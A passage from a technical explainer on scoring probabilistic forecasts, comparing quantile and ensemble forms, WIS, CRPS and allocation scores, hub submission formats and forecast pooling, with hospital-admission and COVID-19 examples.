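| WIS on the nine deciles only | 6.17 | 6.17 | about 6.7 | about 6.3 |
| Weighted quantile score, fair CRPS | 5.56 | 5.63 | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| Exact CRPS of a fitted normal distribution | 5.64 | 5.64 | about 6.0 | about 5.7 |

**Common levels.** The hub's 23 levels include all nine deciles, so two quantile forecasters can be compared exactly on the levels they share. For an ensemble forecaster, sampling error in deciles read off the random members worsens the score by about 8% with ten members and 2% with fifty. This penalty is appropriate if the hospital will read quantiles off the same members to set its staffing. The comparison also ignores the ensemble's information about the tails and the dependence between days.

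**Corrected scores.** The fair CRPS corrects the ensemble scores, and the trapezoidal weights described earlier can correct the quantile scores if the evaluator treats 0 and 1 as the neighbours of the outermost levels. The hub's quantiles then score 5.63, almost the exact CRPS. The deciles score slightly too low, at 5.56, because straight lines between nine points run below the curve of expected losses. These corrections work well for choosing between forecasting systems. They favour a small ensemble if the hospital will only ever receive its ten members, and favour it even more if the members are evenly spaced, because the fair score assumes independent draws.

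**Fitted distributions.** Fitting a normal distribution smooths out some of the sampling noise in a small ensemble, so a ten-member ensemble scores about 6.0 instead of 6.21. But it favours forecasters whose beliefs have the fitted shape. In the earlier example of a neighbouring emergency department that may close, the hospital expects either about 80 or about 120 admissions, with a standard deviation of 5 around each. The true distribution has an expected CRPS of 11.4, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation scores 12.3.

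The fit also changes what a forecaster should report. The two-peaked distribution has a standard deviation of 20.6, but the forecaster can improve the expected score slightly, from 12.3 to 12.2, by spreading the members out so that the fitted standard deviation is 24. The combination of fitting and scoring is therefore improper, even though the CRPS itself is proper.

For ranking forecasts of single days, scoring all forecasts at the same quantile levels is usually the safest choice, because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution and the WIS uses only numbers that the quantile forecasters submitted.

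### When a score needs more than the submitted quantiles

The same problem arises when an evaluator scores the decisions that a forecast would lead to. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* considers a health agency that divides a fixed supply, such as ventilators, among several places to minimise the total unmet need.

The best split gives every place the same chance of running short. If one place had a higher chance than another, moving a ventilator to it would reduce the expected shortage. Each place therefore receives the same quantile of its own forecast, at the level where the amounts add up to the supply. The allocation score is the unmet need that results, minus the part that no split could have avoided.

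Gerding, Reich and their co-authors applied this score to 14-day-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. They assumed a national supply of 15,000 units. In one week, a model called JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best average WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts for individual states were often close, but allocating the supply based on them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

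The two scores agreed more closely over 13 weeks. The same four of the nine models ranked highest on both, though the one with the best WIS came fourth on allocation. The hub's combined forecast left an average of 389 units of avoidable unmet need, compared with 464 for allocating the supply in proportion to population. No individual team's model did better than the population rule.

The shared level rarely matches one of the 23 submitted levels, so the researchers had to reconstruct a full distribution for each state. They drew smooth curves between the quantiles and attached normal tails that matched the two outermost quantiles on each side. They showed that the resulting score is improper if the evaluator reconstructs the distributions after forecasters submit.

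To see how this happens in the hospital example, suppose an agency has supplies for 252.5 patients to divide between two hospitals, and the evaluator has only deciles. Hospital A's admissions follow the usual normal distribution. Hospital B's have the same median and the same 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, but follow the heavier-tailed Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

| | Supplies for A | Supplies for B | Expected unmet need |
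|---|---|---|---|
| Best split under the forecaster's beliefs | 123.3 | 129.2 | 0.128 patients |
| Split the evaluator derives from honest deciles | 125.6 | 126.9 | 0.138 patients |

The best split gives each hospital a 1% chance of running short. The evaluator assumes a normal tail, which is right for A but too thin for B, and so gives B too little. The forecaster can correct this by reporting B's 0.9 quantile as 114.3 instead of the true 112.8, which lengthens the evaluator's tail enough to produce the best split. The false report then has a better expected score than the honest one, which cannot happen under a proper score.

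The loss is tiny here because the supplies cover nearly all demand either way. The researchers found that such discrepancies are relatively minor when the allocations fall between the reported quantiles, but warn that they could be severe in the tails if a forecaster's distribution is, say, lognormal.

Announcing the whole procedure in advance, including the supply, makes the score proper, because forecasters can then choose the quantiles that lead to their best allocation. But those quantiles may differ from the ones they believe, which makes them less useful for other purposes. The paper therefore suggests that hubs collect the allocations directly.

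The WIS avoids this problem, which can arise whenever an evaluator fills in something the forecaster did not submit, such as the trajectories that fps-bench builds from quantile models.

### How time-series benchmarks compare models

The main benchmarks for time-series foundation models score forecasts at a common set of quantile levels. According to Yao and colleagues, GIFT-Eval approximates the CRPS with a weighted quantile loss, fev-bench uses a scaled quantile loss, and a newer benchmark called TIME uses a CRPS computed from quantiles. If a model generates trajectories, the trajectories have to be reduced to quantiles before the model can be ranked.

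This gives quantile models two advantages. Their developers can train them on nearly the same loss that the benchmark uses, and their quantiles have no sampling error. PathFM's evenly spaced random inputs reduce the sampling error of trajectory models.

TimesFM-3 ranks first on both fev-bench and TIME, ahead of the larger PathFM model, which ranks second and third. These rankings don't measure how well a model captures dependence between dates, so a user who needs the total for a week should not choose a model from them alone.

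### Which forecasting hubs collect samples

Infectious-disease hubs have begun to collect both quantile and ensemble forecasts. Many use hubverse, a set of shared data formats and open-source tools. A hub can request outputs including means, medians, quantiles, probabilities of categories, and samples (hubverse's word for ensemble members).

A hub's organisers can require samples and set how many each team must supply. According to hubverse's *Sample output type*, they can also specify which predictions each sample must link. For example, a hub can require each sample to cover all forecast dates for one place, so that it forms a trajectory. The software then rejects files in which every date has its own sample numbers.

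This check covers only the labels, not the dependence between weeks, so a team could draw each week independently, give the draws a shared number and still pass. FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting hub, therefore asks teams how they constructed their trajectories.

| Hub | Quantiles | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| FluSight, 2025–26 season | Main format | Optional pilot, exactly 100 per prediction |
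| CDC's COVID-19 Forecast Hub | Required for admissions | Optional |
| Some scenario hubs | Optional | 100 to 300 trajectories |
| US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub | Not the main format | Main format for scoring distributions |

CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* asks teams to submit samples only if each one is a trajectory across weeks, and not to draw them afterwards from their quantiles. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* requires every team to submit quantiles of weekly admissions for each place it covers, and accepts trajectories as an extra. Forecasts for single weeks can therefore be compared at the same quantile levels, and teams that submit trajectories also describe the dependence between weeks.

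Samples matter more when a forecast covers several quantities that depend on each other. The Variant Nowcast Hub collects estimates of the share of infections that each coronavirus variant causes. The shares must add up to one, so a higher share for one variant means a lower combined share for the others, which separate quantiles for each variant can't express. MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* that the hub limits the list of variants to ten categories, partly so that teams can supply enough samples for every place and date. Scenario hubs, which project what would happen under stated assumptions, also rely on sampled trajectories because their users ask about peaks and cumulative totals.

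Many of the quantiles submitted to hubs are computed from simulated trajectories. In its guide to preparing submissions, CDC starts with simulated daily admissions, sums them by week within each simulation, and then computes the 23 quantiles. CDC warns against summing daily quantiles instead. Summing within each simulation gives correct weekly quantiles, but information about how one week's admissions relate to the next week's is lost unless the team also submits the trajectories.

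### How hub software scores each form

*Tools for Scoring and Evaluating Hubverse Model Outputs* (Krystalli, Reich and colleagues, 2026) describes hubEvals, the hubverse scoring software. hubEvals scores quantile forecasts with measures such as the WIS and interval coverage. By default, it scores samples one prediction at a time, with measures such as the CRPS. If the evaluator names the columns that stay constant within each sample, such as the place and the forecast date, hubEvals scores the remaining dimensions jointly with the energy score. Its change log lists the variogram score as another joint option.

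The software accepts only one form of output per call, so it never puts a WIS and a CRPS in the same ranking. An evaluator could still copy both into one table and repeat the mistake from the start of this section. The evaluator has to compute the hub's 23 quantiles from a team's samples before ranking that team against teams that submitted quantiles. With 100 samples, the 0.99 quantile depends on the one or two highest values.

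Samples also need to be grouped carefully. If some teams link weeks in their samples and others draw each week separately, a joint score across weeks evaluates the second group on dependence between weeks, which they did not claim to forecast. Krystalli and colleagues warn that joint scores are correct only if the evaluator's grouping matches the hub's configuration and the samples that teams submitted.

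### Combining forecasts from several teams

The form also affects how a hub can combine forecasts. Suppose two teams forecast the hospital's admissions. One expects about 90 and the other about 110, and both give a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5.

With quantiles, the simplest method is to average the two values at each level. At level 0.9, the teams report 96.4 and 116.4, so the combined value is 106.4. Averaging at every level gives a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 5. With ensembles, the simplest method is to pool the members into one larger set, which has one peak near 90 and another near 110.

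| | Averaged quantiles | Pooled members |
|---|---|---|
| Number of peaks | One | Two |
| Standard deviation | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| Chance of 95 to 105 admissions | 68% | 16% |
| Chance of more than 110 admissions | 2% | 25% |
| 0.9 quantile | 106.4 | 114.2 |

The averaged forecast puts most of its probability on values that both teams consider unlikely. This is sensible if the teams are looking at the same situation and their errors tend to cancel, so the truth usually lies between their forecasts. It is a serious mistake if they disagree about whether the neighbouring emergency department will close, because then one team is right and the other is wrong.

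Which method is calibrated depends on how outcomes are distributed. If outcomes follow the two-peaked pool, the averaged forecast's 80% interval contains only 24% of them, while the pool's 80% interval contains more than 99% if outcomes follow the averaged distribution. Past forecasts can help an organiser judge which distribution is closer to the truth.

An equal-weight pool of two normal forecasts with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If these two forecasts had a standard deviation of 10, their pool would have a single broad peak, but it would still be wider than the averaged forecast.

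The COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined teams' quantiles at each level, as the allocation study describes. An organiser can also pool quantile forecasts, but first has to reconstruct each team's distribution, including its tails. Averaging quantiles taken from ensembles is possible too, but it produces a list of quantiles for each date instead of a set of trajectories. Pooling the ensembles keeps every trajectory, with whatever dependence its team gave it.

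Pooling also requires a decision about weights. If one team supplies 100 trajectories and another supplies 300, simply merging the files gives the second team three-quarters of the weight. The organiser can avoid this by weighting the members or by drawing the same number from each team. Wadsworth and colleagues give the general formula for a pool of M forecasts,

p(x) = Σ wₘ × pₘ(x),

where pₘ is the m-th team's probability density and the weights wₘ add up to one.

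One proposal is for hubs to collect a third form, in which each team describes its forecast as a weighted mixture of named distributions, such as two normal curves. A file then needs only a few numbers for each prediction. The mixture has a density, so it can be evaluated with the logarithmic score, and a pool of mixtures is itself a mixture. But a team that submits a separate mixture for each week still leaves out the dependence between weeks.

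### Choosing the form, the score and the check

Comparisons are easiest when the organiser decides what users will ask before collecting any forecasts. The whole-week band in the table below follows the method of Perez-Diaz and colleagues, who find each trajectory's largest deviation from the daily centre, measured in units of that day's spread. The 0.8 quantile of these deviations sets the width of an 80% band. For the hospital, the band is 87.2 to 112.8 if the days move together and 78.5 to 121.5 if they are independent. The band reflects only the model's own uncertainty, so the forecaster should check it against later weeks.

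| The user's question | Form needed | Score | Calibration check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many beds should we staff tomorrow? | One quantile, at level 1 − C/L | Pinball loss at that level | Share of days at or below the quantile |
| What range should we expect tomorrow? | Two quantiles | Interval score | Coverage, with each end tested separately |
| How likely are more than 110 admissions tomorrow? | An ensemble, or quantiles on both sides of 110 | Brier score | Reliability diagram for that event |
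| Which team forecasts single days best? | Quantiles at levels that all teams share | WIS on those levels | Coverage at each level |
| Which ensemble system should we develop? | Ensembles with independent members | Fair CRPS | Rank histogram, and spread against error |
| Will this week's total exceed 750? | Trajectories, or a forecast of the total itself | Brier score for the event, CRPS for the total | Reliability diagram, or rank histogram of the total |
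| When will admissions first exceed 110? | Trajectories | CRPS of the crossing date | Rank histogram of the crossing date |
| What range will hold all week? | Trajectories | Energy score of the trajectories | Share of weeks that stay entirely inside the band |
| Will this staff rota cope with realistic weeks? | Trajectories | Energy and variogram scores | Daily rank histograms, then one for whole trajectories |
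| How should two hospitals share supplies? | Quantiles at one shared level, or the split itself | Allocation score, announced in advance | Share of days on which each hospital runs short |
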